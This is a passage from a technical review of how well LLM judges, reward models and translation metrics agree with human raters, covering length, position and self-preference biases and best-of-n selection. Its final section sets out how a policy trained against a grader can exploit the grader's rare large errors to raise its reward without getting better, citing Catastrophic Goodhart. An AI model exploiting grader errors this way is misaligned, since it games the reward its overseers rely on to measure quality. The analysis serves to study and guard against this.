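| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.511, although its raw agreement was 0.849. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for MT-Bench's three verdicts, correcting the raw figure for chance gives 0.77. The rest of the gap comes from ties, which kappa includes and the raw figure leaves out. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67 per cent agreement with ties counted, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

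The raters agree with each other 63 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, so the best judges, with a kappa of 0.5, agree with a rater at least as often as another rater would. The raters' disagreements leave the judges little room to improve, which helps to explain why OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). Their kappas differ more on JudgeBench, where each pair has a correct answer (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

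A judge that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. However, ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because judges with adjacent ranks differ by less than 0.01 on average.

Norman and colleagues also gave judges the same comparisons several times and showed each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, but Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, favouring one position in about 69 per cent of its verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so its verdicts and its bias hardly changed from one run to the next.

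The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, although earlier studies had found a large one. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues warn that they used a single prompt and a single measure of this bias. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, so their results may not hold for judges that reason before they answer.

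### The 2025 evaluation of translation graders

At WMT in 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 graders with human raters. The graders scored translations in 16 language pairs, from about 20 translation systems per pair. The source texts were long and deliberately difficult. The table gives average scores for some of the graders on the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy, and the item-level measure is pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which compares translations of the same source text.

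| Grader | Type | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model, uses the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
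| MetricX-25 | learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET (2022) | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the translation | learned metric | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that sees only the source | learned metric | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at comparing systems, but simple comparisons with a reference worked best for single translations. YiSi-1, which ranked first on single translations, works much like BERTScore but gives rarer words more weight. Learned metrics had done better in previous years, and Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising.

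At the item level, the control that sees only the source has to give every translation of it the same score, so it is right only when people also scored two translations equally, as they did for about 19 per cent of pairs. A grader that assigned scores at random, without ties, would be right on half of the other 81 per cent, or about 40 per cent of all pairs. YiSi-1's 56 per cent is a modest improvement on that. The control that sees only the translation cannot compare its meaning with the source, yet it did as well as GPT-4.1 on single translations.

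Eleven of the twelve general models that the organisers prompted as judges scored below 0.40 at item level, worse than random scores would, although several of them were among the best at comparing systems. The most likely reason is that they gave too many equal scores. The organisers asked them for a whole number from 0 to 100, and tie calibration can't separate scores that are already equal. Ties do much less harm at system level, because two systems' averages can differ even when most of their individual scores are the same.

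Graders that rely on a reference agree less closely with people when the reference is worse. In five language pairs, raters ranked the reference alone in first place. In three others (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German), they ranked it about halfway down. The average system-level score was lower in those three pairs than in the first five, by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF. For GPT-4.1, which didn't see the reference, it was only 0.030 lower.

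The organisers also worked out how large a lead in automatic scores must be before people are likely to notice it. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points gave 80 per cent confidence that the difference in BLEU scores was statistically significant, but it took a lead of 3.0 points to give the same confidence that human ratings would differ significantly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the two thresholds were 1.5 and 6.1 points out of 100.

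### Graders compared with a second human rater

WMT collected two human ratings of each translation for 14 of the language pairs, so the second rating could be used as a benchmark for the graders. It arrived too late for a full comparison of scores, but Lavie and colleagues used it in two other tests.

In one test, automatic graders had to find catastrophic translations, defined as those whose first rating was below 10 out of 100. The measure was F1, which is high only if a grader finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms.

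| Target language | Second human rating | Best grader |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

In the first three languages, many systems had written in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. People recognised this more reliably than any grader. The source-only control was given no translations, but it scored 76 per cent for Arabic because so many of the translations were catastrophic. More than a dozen graders scored no higher. In the last three languages, the two human ratings often disagreed about which translations were catastrophic, and the best graders did about as well as the second rating or better.

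The other test was to mark which characters of a translation were wrong. The second human rating had an average F1 of 47 per cent, while the best submitted grader averaged 13 per cent. For some languages, even people rarely marked the same characters. For English–Japanese, the second human rating scored only 12 per cent, and one of the graders scored 10 per cent.

Other teams contributed challenge sets, collections of examples designed to expose particular weaknesses. CoDrift contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, and learned metrics such as MetricX often gave them high scores. GAMBIT+ pairs a masculine with a feminine translation of a text that doesn't specify a worker's gender. Every grader in the analysis scored the two versions differently, with average gaps ranging from under 4 per cent to over 100 per cent. MSLC25 showed that some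 graders give unexpected scores to empty translations.

### The 2026 evaluation

LLM judges led at both levels a year later. WMT (2026) set the task for 21 language pairs and asked participants who could not cover them all to prioritise eight. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces some of the organisers' results for those eight.

| Grader | System level | Item level |
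|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (uses Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

The item-level scores are not comparable with those of 2025, because WMT changed the measure. The new one, pairwise difference Pearson, correlates the gap between two translations' human scores with the gap between their automatic scores. It counts a tie between a judge's scores as a gap of zero rather than an outright mistake, which suits judges that use few distinct numbers. The references also changed, from professional translations made from scratch to corrected machine translations or synthetic text, and the judges were newer models. Each of these changes could have contributed to the LLM judges' lead on single translations, but the scores alone can't show how much.

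In *Hy-MT3*, the LLM-based grader gemba-poly scored lower than the conventional metric chrF at both levels, which contradicts the report's statement that all the LLM-based graders clearly outperform conventional metrics. Tencent's own grader, TransRubric, marks errors against a rubric before it gives a score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as its judge, it scored 0.920 and 0.744, hardly different from Gemini 3.6 Flash without TransRubric.

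Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 217 source texts, each with three translations. Experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to set the standard. TransRubric ordered 59.9 per cent of translation pairs the same way as this standard, compared with 54.7 per cent for the average annotator and 61.3 per cent for the best. The annotators may have had an advantage, because the standard was based on their scores.

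*Hy-MT3* also describes the grader as far more consistent than people, but it compares one grader's variation across runs with the differences between ten people. The grader's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, while the ten annotators' scores had a standard deviation of 15.6. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across runs despite its strong position bias.

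### One judge and two panels

In all these comparisons, the result depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, measured how much this can matter using SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings separate. The automatic grader was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model.

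| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judge seems to work fairly well when compared only with the experts' ratings, but not at all when compared only with the crowdworkers'. A better judge would not have closed this gap. Across six models of increasing size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' own ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly.

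The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the reliability of the crowdworkers' average was 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79, so both panels would have passed the usual check on rater reliability.

Narayanan then tested what each panel was responding to. The test uses eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups:

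$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the score of summary $i$, $\bar y$ the overall average, and $\bar y_g$ the average of the $n_g$ summaries in group $g$. The groups can be either the 16 systems or the 100 articles. Suppose two systems summarise two articles. A rater who gives both summaries of the first article 5 and both summaries of the second article 2 has an $\eta^2$ of 1 by article and 0 by system. If the rater instead gives one system 5 twice and the other 2 twice, the values are reversed.

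Narayanan shuffled the group labels 2,000 times to estimate how much variation between groups would arise by chance. The expected $\eta^2$ was 0.009 for systems and 0.062 for articles.

| Scores from | $\eta^2$ by system | $\eta^2$ by article |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

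The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article but not with the system that summarized it, so these raters must have responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, perhaps its topic. Their ratings therefore could not have shown which system was best, which is the benchmark's purpose.

The study doesn't explain why the panels diverged. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone, so the difference in procedure may matter as much as the difference in people. Narayanan tested only one family of models, with one prompt, on one dataset. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval has two separate panels rating the same individual texts in a form that allows this analysis, so nobody knows how common such divergence is. Freitag and co-workers had already found in 2021 that crowd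 workers and professional translators ranked translation systems in substantially different orders.

### Fiction

Readers disagree about more in fiction than in translations, because a story has no source text to be faithful to. *LitBench* (2025), by Fein, Russo and colleagues, tests judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story in each pair is better. The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73 per cent of pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Reward models trained on about 44,000 similar pairs reached 78 per cent. The votes are a rough guide to how a panel of readers would judge the same stories, because they come from users of one forum, who choose what to read and can see what others liked.

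Automatic graders agreed much less with professional writers in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024). Ten writers assessed 48 short stories, some by professional authors and others by language models, using 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. The tests covered qualities such as originality and character development. No language model that applied the same tests gave answers that correlated positively with the writers' answers. The models used as judges date from 2023, and current models may do better.

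The choice of readers also matters for fiction. In a 2025 study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained writers strongly preferred passages by human authors to imitations that AI models produced from a prompt, but ordinary readers had no such clear preference. An automatic grader could not have matched both groups, so developers have to decide whether they want fiction to please writers or the general public before they can say whether a grader is accurate.

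### Where agreement is high and where it is low

Bavaresco and co-workers compared 11 language models with human ratings on 20 tasks in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), the widest survey of tasks. No model was best on every task, and the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Narayanan found the opposite, but both results can be true. Few datasets have experts and non-experts rating the same texts, so such a survey mostly compares experts on some tasks with non-experts on others. Researchers may give non-experts the easier tasks, which could explain the higher agreement.

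Agreement also depends on how serious the flaws in a text are. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four LLMs mark errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations that three people had already marked independently. When a match required agreement on both the place and severity of an error, the F1 for major errors was 0.45 between two people and 0.43 between the best LLM and a person. For minor errors, the figures were 0.33 and 0.17. This larger gap matters more as translation systems improve, because minor errors increasingly decide which system is better.

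People in this study also agreed little on overall scores. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for numerical scores. Alpha was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, both between people and between people and LLMs. More elaborate graders may do better at marking errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that its strongest LLM-based evaluator marks errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

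Automatic graders agree with people even less on languages with little written material. SSA-MTE, a WMT25 challenge set, has more than 12,000 human ratings of translations for 11 language pairs involving Sub-Saharan African languages. Most graders had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the ratings, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was around 0.1. MetricX-25, which uses a 12-billion-parameter language model, did about as well as the much simpler chrF.

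Automatic graders agree with people most when comparing systems over many texts, since errors on individual texts partly cancel out. Agreement is also high when one answer is clearly wrong, as on JudgeBench, where the best judges picked the correct answer more than 95 per cent of the time. It is much lower when graders compare good texts that differ in small ways, or when they judge fiction or texts in languages they handle poorly. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning depend on comparing individual texts that are often close in quality, where agreement is lower.

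## Why do automatic graders and human readers diverge?

Some of the disagreement between a grader and its readers is random, and some is systematic. For text $i$, the grader's score is

$$m_i=t_i+b_i+e_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the score readers would give, $b_i$ is an error that comes with some feature of the text, such as its length, and $e_i$ is a random error that changes if the grader scores the text again. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. Averaged over 100 texts, it shrinks to about 1 point, and over 10,000 texts to 0.1. But if the grader also adds 5 points to every long answer, a system that always writes long answers keeps all 5 points, however many texts anyone scores.

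Systematic grader error does not bias a comparison between two systems if it affects both systems' texts equally. In training, however, it is more dangerous than random error because a policy can learn to exploit it, for example by writing longer answers when the grader favours length.

### Length and other surface features

A reward model can learn to favour length from sensible human choices. Suppose people chose the longer of two summaries 60 per cent of the time because longer summaries usually covered more of the post. A reward model whose only input was length would minimise its training loss by scoring the longer summary ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher, which corresponds to a 60 per cent preference. It would give the same advantage to a summary lengthened by repeating a sentence. Real reward models also respond to content, which weakens this bias but does not necessarily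 remove it. Models could learn to favour headings, bullet points and a confident tone in the same way, and fluency may explain why learned metrics overrated the CoDrift translations that departed from their source.

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that favours them is not necessarily biased. The cleanest test for bias is to lengthen an answer without improving it. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports such a test with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Redundant padding misled it in 7.5 per cent of English cases and 25 per cent of Hindi ones, even though the padding method was the same. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, studied LLMs that rate how relevant a passage is to a search. They attribute the inflated ratings to bias rather than random fluctuation, and their controlled experiments showed that ratings can depend heavily on passage length and surface wording.

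Norman and colleagues found near-zero correlations between length and verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench. This seems to conflict with the results above, but it is weak evidence that judges now ignore padding, because the correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction, and none of the 21 values reached 0.011. Even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be longer.

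One way to correct for length is to fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from the two systems and the difference in length, then use it to estimate the verdict at equal length. Suppose a chatbot wins 60 per cent of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the model attributes 0.30 of that to its longer answers. The corrected win rate is about 53 per cent. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 version of an automatic chatbot benchmark, uses this kind of correction. It can make comparisons between systems fairer, but it also removes credit for length that readers found useful, and it doesn't adjust for features that nobody measured.

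### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two answers, we can write its preference for the first as $q+p$, where $q$ is how much better it rates the first answer and $p$ is a bonus for coming first. After a swap, its preference for the new first answer is $-q+p$. If $p$ is 0.5, an answer that leads by 2 points wins in both orders, but an answer that leads by 0.3 wins only when it comes first. Order bias therefore decides the close comparisons, which matter most in best-of-n.

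If the bonus is the same in both orders, a developer can remove it by running both and taking half the difference between the two leans, which gives $q$. This works if the judge outputs a score or a probability. If it outputs only a verdict, the developer can treat a reversal as a tie, which removes the bias but doesn't identify the better answer.

Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, 13 were within 5 percentage points of an even split between the first and second answers. Judges still often reversed their verdicts when the answers were swapped. Among the 16 tested for consistency, the median judge did so in 9 per cent of MT-Bench comparisons and 17 per cent of the harder JudgeBench ones. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13 to 38 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Earlier studies had found reversal rates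 between 25 and 50 per cent.

A judge can also change its verdict often when the order is swapped, without favouring either position. In Swahili, the judge in *BabelJudge* gave consistent verdicts after a swap only 48 per cent of the time, about what coin-flipping would produce, yet its preference for one position was small. Its Swahili verdicts therefore look mostly random. Swapping the order exposes this problem but can't fix it, because the verdicts contain little information to recover.

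### A preference for familiar text

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews research which found that LLM judges can recognise text from their own model and tend to favour it. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, as well as to which model family wrote it. This is plausible because a language model assigns a high probability to text like its own, and a judge may rate such text higher even when it is no better.

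A judge that scores its own text highly is not necessarily biased, since the text may be better. Suppose a judge picks its own model's answer over a rival's in 70 per cent of pairs, and readers pick the same model's answer in 60 per cent. Only the 10-point difference needs explaining, and it might still reflect a preference that many judges share, such as one for long answers. If a judge from another model family also picks that model's answer in 70 per cent of pairs, the difference is not due to self-preference.

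A stricter test would compare a model's output with human work that is clearly better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six recent models that Epoch AI, a research group, tested on tasks from its own work met its standard for employees. If one of these models preferred its own output to human work that did meet the standard, quality could not explain the preference. That would be stronger evidence of bias than a high self-rating alone, but it would not show whether the model prefers its own text or machine-written text in general.

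The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family. This helps if the judge favours only its own model's text, but it helps less if the judge favours any text that resembles what it would have written, because many models write alike. Removing the model's name from the text has the same limitation.

Giving the judge a reference answer may work better. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers to factual questions. A judge that has the correct answer has less need to rely on whether a response sounds right. But this remedy is hardest to apply to open-ended writing, where no single answer is correct.

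### Judging without a reference

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out what a good answer would contain. If it can't, it can only assess whether the answer is plausible. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how much this matters with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program, rather than human raters, computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 per cent were correct.

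| Judge and information | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, correct answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, question and response only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, correct answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, question and response only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

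Retrieving up to eight passages per question made little difference to Claude's grading because many questions asked for a median or a count over far more papers. With these passages, Claude's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8 per cent, almost exactly the true figure, because it rejected a third of the correct answers but accepted about as many wrong ones.

Such cancellation is unreliable because errors can cluster in one system, and adding more questions does not correct this. When Claude saw only the question and response, it accepted between 6 and 11 per cent of wrong answers from systems that relied on retrieved text, but 46.6 per cent of those from a system that queried the database. It therefore estimated the database system's accuracy at 66 per cent when it was actually 53 per cent. Qwen3-14B did worse, ranking first a system that answered from memory and was right only 4 per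 cent of the time.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test against human judgement for writing. In the study, 36 people with backgrounds in writing rated nine model-written texts for each of 200 assignments. The researchers then checked how often GPT-5.2, as the judge, put two texts in the same order as the raters, both with the full prompt and with one component removed at a time. The full prompt included a rubric and a reference, usually the professional text on which the assignment was based.

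| Assignment | Full prompt | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Edit a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Write a text from scratch | 92% | 72% | 56% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so without a reference the judge was barely useful for texts written from scratch. These assignments also gave the judge the least other information, since the other three supplied a surrounding text, an outline or a draft.

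Automatic judges tend to be generous as well as inaccurate when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that their scores then cluster near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges gave wrong answers too much credit in experiments covering three languages. Adding reference information reversed up to 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings. These changes generally agreed with human ratings on the subset that people had also rated.

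A reference answer can help a judge when the correct answer is known, but it can mislead the judge when many different texts would be acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge assessed 500 pairs with a known correct answer. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the last gain arises simply because a correct answer repeats the reference. On 310 summaries, a reference led the judge to mark more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

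The two writing results are compatible because the tasks differed. In *RAVEL*, the judge chose the better of two texts, using a professional example as a standard. In the summary experiment, the judge checked particular sentences for errors, and it may have treated a difference from the reference as a mistake. A developer who supplies references for open-ended work should therefore check with readers that the judge does not penalise good texts for differing from the reference.

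### Rating scales and repeated runs

Even the range of the rating scale can change how well an LLM judge agrees with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They compared the students' average with the LLMs' average using an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, falls if one group is consistently stricter. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

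This isn't a strong reason to use a scale of 0 to 5 everywhere. The items came from six benchmarks, with 25 from each, and on MT-Bench the LLMs agreed best with the students on the scale of 0 to 10. The type of task mattered much more than the scale. On the scale of 0 to 5, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, but 0.582 for news summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The LLMs also disagreed with one another about the summaries, while the students largely agreed. On the same scale, the reliability of the average score was 0.57 for the LLMs and 0.93 for the students. Part of that gap arises because there were twelve students and only six LLMs, but by the formula for averaging raters, six students would still have reached about 0.87.

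Language model judges can also give different verdicts on the same prompt, because they normally choose each word at random according to its probability. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of them on MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 per cent of comparisons. Norman and colleagues switched off this random sampling and found much higher consistency on the same benchmark, with an average test–retest reliability of 0.943, but they also used different and mostly newer models.

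An obvious remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on SummaC, a benchmark with human labels for whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. If a judge is right with probability $p$ and its errors in different runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

The fourth column of the table applies this formula to the balanced accuracy of a single run, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

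| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% | 79.2% |

The majority vote helped every judge, but Qwen3-32B gained only 1.2 points. It could have gained almost 10 if its errors had been independent across runs, so most of its mistakes must recur. Repeating the prompt can't remove those mistakes, and averaging different judges removes only the errors they don't share.

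Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but their evidence is weak because the losses in their table are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. A different problem is that switching off sampling makes verdicts repeatable but no more accurate, so the judge makes the same error on a given text every time. A training procedure can then learn to produce texts that the judge overrates, including those it would have overrated only occasionally with sampling on.

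### When judge and reader answer different questions

An automatic grader usually scores a text on the criteria in its prompt, while a human reader reacts to the text as a whole. Suppose a grader gives a story 5 out of 5 for grammar, structure and consistency, and 1 for originality. The average is 4, but a reader who wanted to be surprised may stop after a page. Even if each score is right, the average can overstate how much that reader liked the story.

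This cause is hard to isolate, because an experiment would need the same readers to give both an overall reaction and a score for each criterion. The rubric results from Feng and colleagues are close to such a test. Without the rubric, the judge's agreement with the raters fell by 10 to 20 points, most of all for texts written from scratch. This is probably because the judge applied a different standard of good writing from the raters'. However, the raters had been trained on written guidelines, and if these overlapped with the rubric, the judge's agreement with untrained readers could be lower.

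Raters, human or automatic, may use the same word for a criterion but mean different things by it. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's analysis of SummEval, the best agreement between an LLM judge and the experts was 0.726, for factual consistency. Agreement was much lower for fluency, and for some judges it was negative. Using the same ratings, Narayanan found that experts and crowdworkers also diverge.

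Training a grader on human choices avoids having to write down what readers are judging. For fiction, reward models trained on Reddit votes predicted new votes slightly better than the best general model did. But a grader trained this way can also learn shortcuts, such as using length to predict which text readers chose.

### How a judge forms a score

An automatic grader that scores a flawed summary lower may have detected the flaw or reacted to something else in the text. To find out which, *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examined the internals of Themis and Prometheus, two open models built for grading. The study used GPT-4o to insert one error into each of many news summaries. Four types of error affected readability, such as a wrong tense or preposition, and four affected content, such as a wrong name or number. The study collected no human ratings and treated the original summary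 as better than the altered one.

The main method, causal tracing, compares a judge's internal state on the original and the flawed summary. The researchers run the judge on the flawed one, but at a chosen layer and word they replace the internal values with those from the original. They then calculate

$$\text{effect}=\frac{X_{\text{patched}}-X_{\text{flawed}}}{X_{\text{original}}-X_{\text{flawed}}},$$

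where $X$ is a measure of the judge's rating. If the original gets 4.5, the flawed summary 2.5 and the patched run 4.0, the effect is 0.75. The values at that place therefore account for much of the difference in rating.

Themis and Prometheus both have 32 layers, and both formed the score in two stages. The earliest layers registered the altered word. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, then compared it with its context and passed the result to the end of the prompt, mostly by about layer 15. Later layers combined this information into a rating, which became readable around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The lower scores came from processing the actual error and reflected how serious it was. Themis typically gave a summary 2 out of 5 if it had a swapped name or a reversed meaning, and 4 if it had a wrong tense.

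Surface features such as length or a confident tone may still influence judges. The experiment could not detect this because Vasava and Jiang left out changes of style, which are hard to trace to individual words. They also kept only pairs in which the planted error changed the rating. The two stages therefore describe how these judges respond to errors they notice, and may not explain why they miss others.

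To see what training as a judge adds, the researchers repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B, the general model that Themis was built from. Llama already passed information about errors to the end of the prompt through much the same layers, but the two stages were less distinct and the rating became readable two layers later. The planted errors changed its rating in only about 39 per cent of pairs, far fewer than for Themis. Training seems to have made an existing ability more sensitive rather than created a new one.

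## What happens when text is optimised against a single grader?

A developer who keeps the texts that a grader scores highest tends to keep those it overrates, so the score rises by more than the quality does. The quality may still improve a great deal, depending on what kind of mistakes the grader makes and how hard the developer searches for high scores.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a grader's score for a text is

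$$s=q+e,$$

where $q$ is the text's quality and $e$ is the grader's error. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 candidates has an expected score of 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of a high score on average. The winner's expected quality is 1.25, and the other 1.25 points are error.

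Quality still rises in this case because a text with a higher score is more likely to be good, however high the scores go. A perfect grader would have given an expected quality of 1.77, so this grader achieves 71 per cent of the possible gain. In this simple model, that share equals the correlation between the grader's scores and quality (0.71) for any number of candidates, so the correlation roughly predicts what best-of-n will achieve. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores for answers to the same prompt, and it recovered 21 per cent of the possible gain, a little less than the 27 per cent the model predicts.

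With 1,024 candidates instead of 16, the expected score would be 4.59 and the expected quality 2.30. The score would overstate the improvement by a factor of two, as before, but the longer search would not reduce the expected quality.

### When quality falls

The result changes if the grader occasionally makes a very large error. Suppose one text in a thousand contains something that makes the grader give it 20 points regardless of quality. Such a text will outscore every ordinary candidate. The table shows the expected quality of the winner when these texts are average (0) and when they are bad (−2).

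| Candidates | Normal errors only | Chance that a misread text wins | Quality if misread texts are average | Quality if misread texts are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 2% | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 23% | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | 64% | 0.82 | −0.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | 0.00 | −2.00 |

Selecting text with the grader does little harm with 16 candidates but is useless or worse with 10,000. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. When the grader's errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, the very highest scores consist almost entirely of error.

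*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in reinforcement learning, if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the original model, even under a KL penalty. The penalty fails because a policy can exploit a rare text while barely changing. Suppose the original model writes a certain text once in a million attempts, and the grader gives it 1,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a hundred attempts gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08, so with the coefficient of 0.05 mentioned earlier, the penalty is 0.004 points. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to better text. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be of this safer kind. A grader whose scores stop at 100 cannot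 have heavy tails in the strict sense, but the table shows that one large, rare error is enough to cause a similar failure.

Quality can also fall because optimisation produces text unlike any the grader was trained on, where error measurements from ordinary text no longer apply. Such text stays rare among the candidates in best-of-n, even if it often scores highest, but reinforcement learning can make it common.

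### Two early experiments

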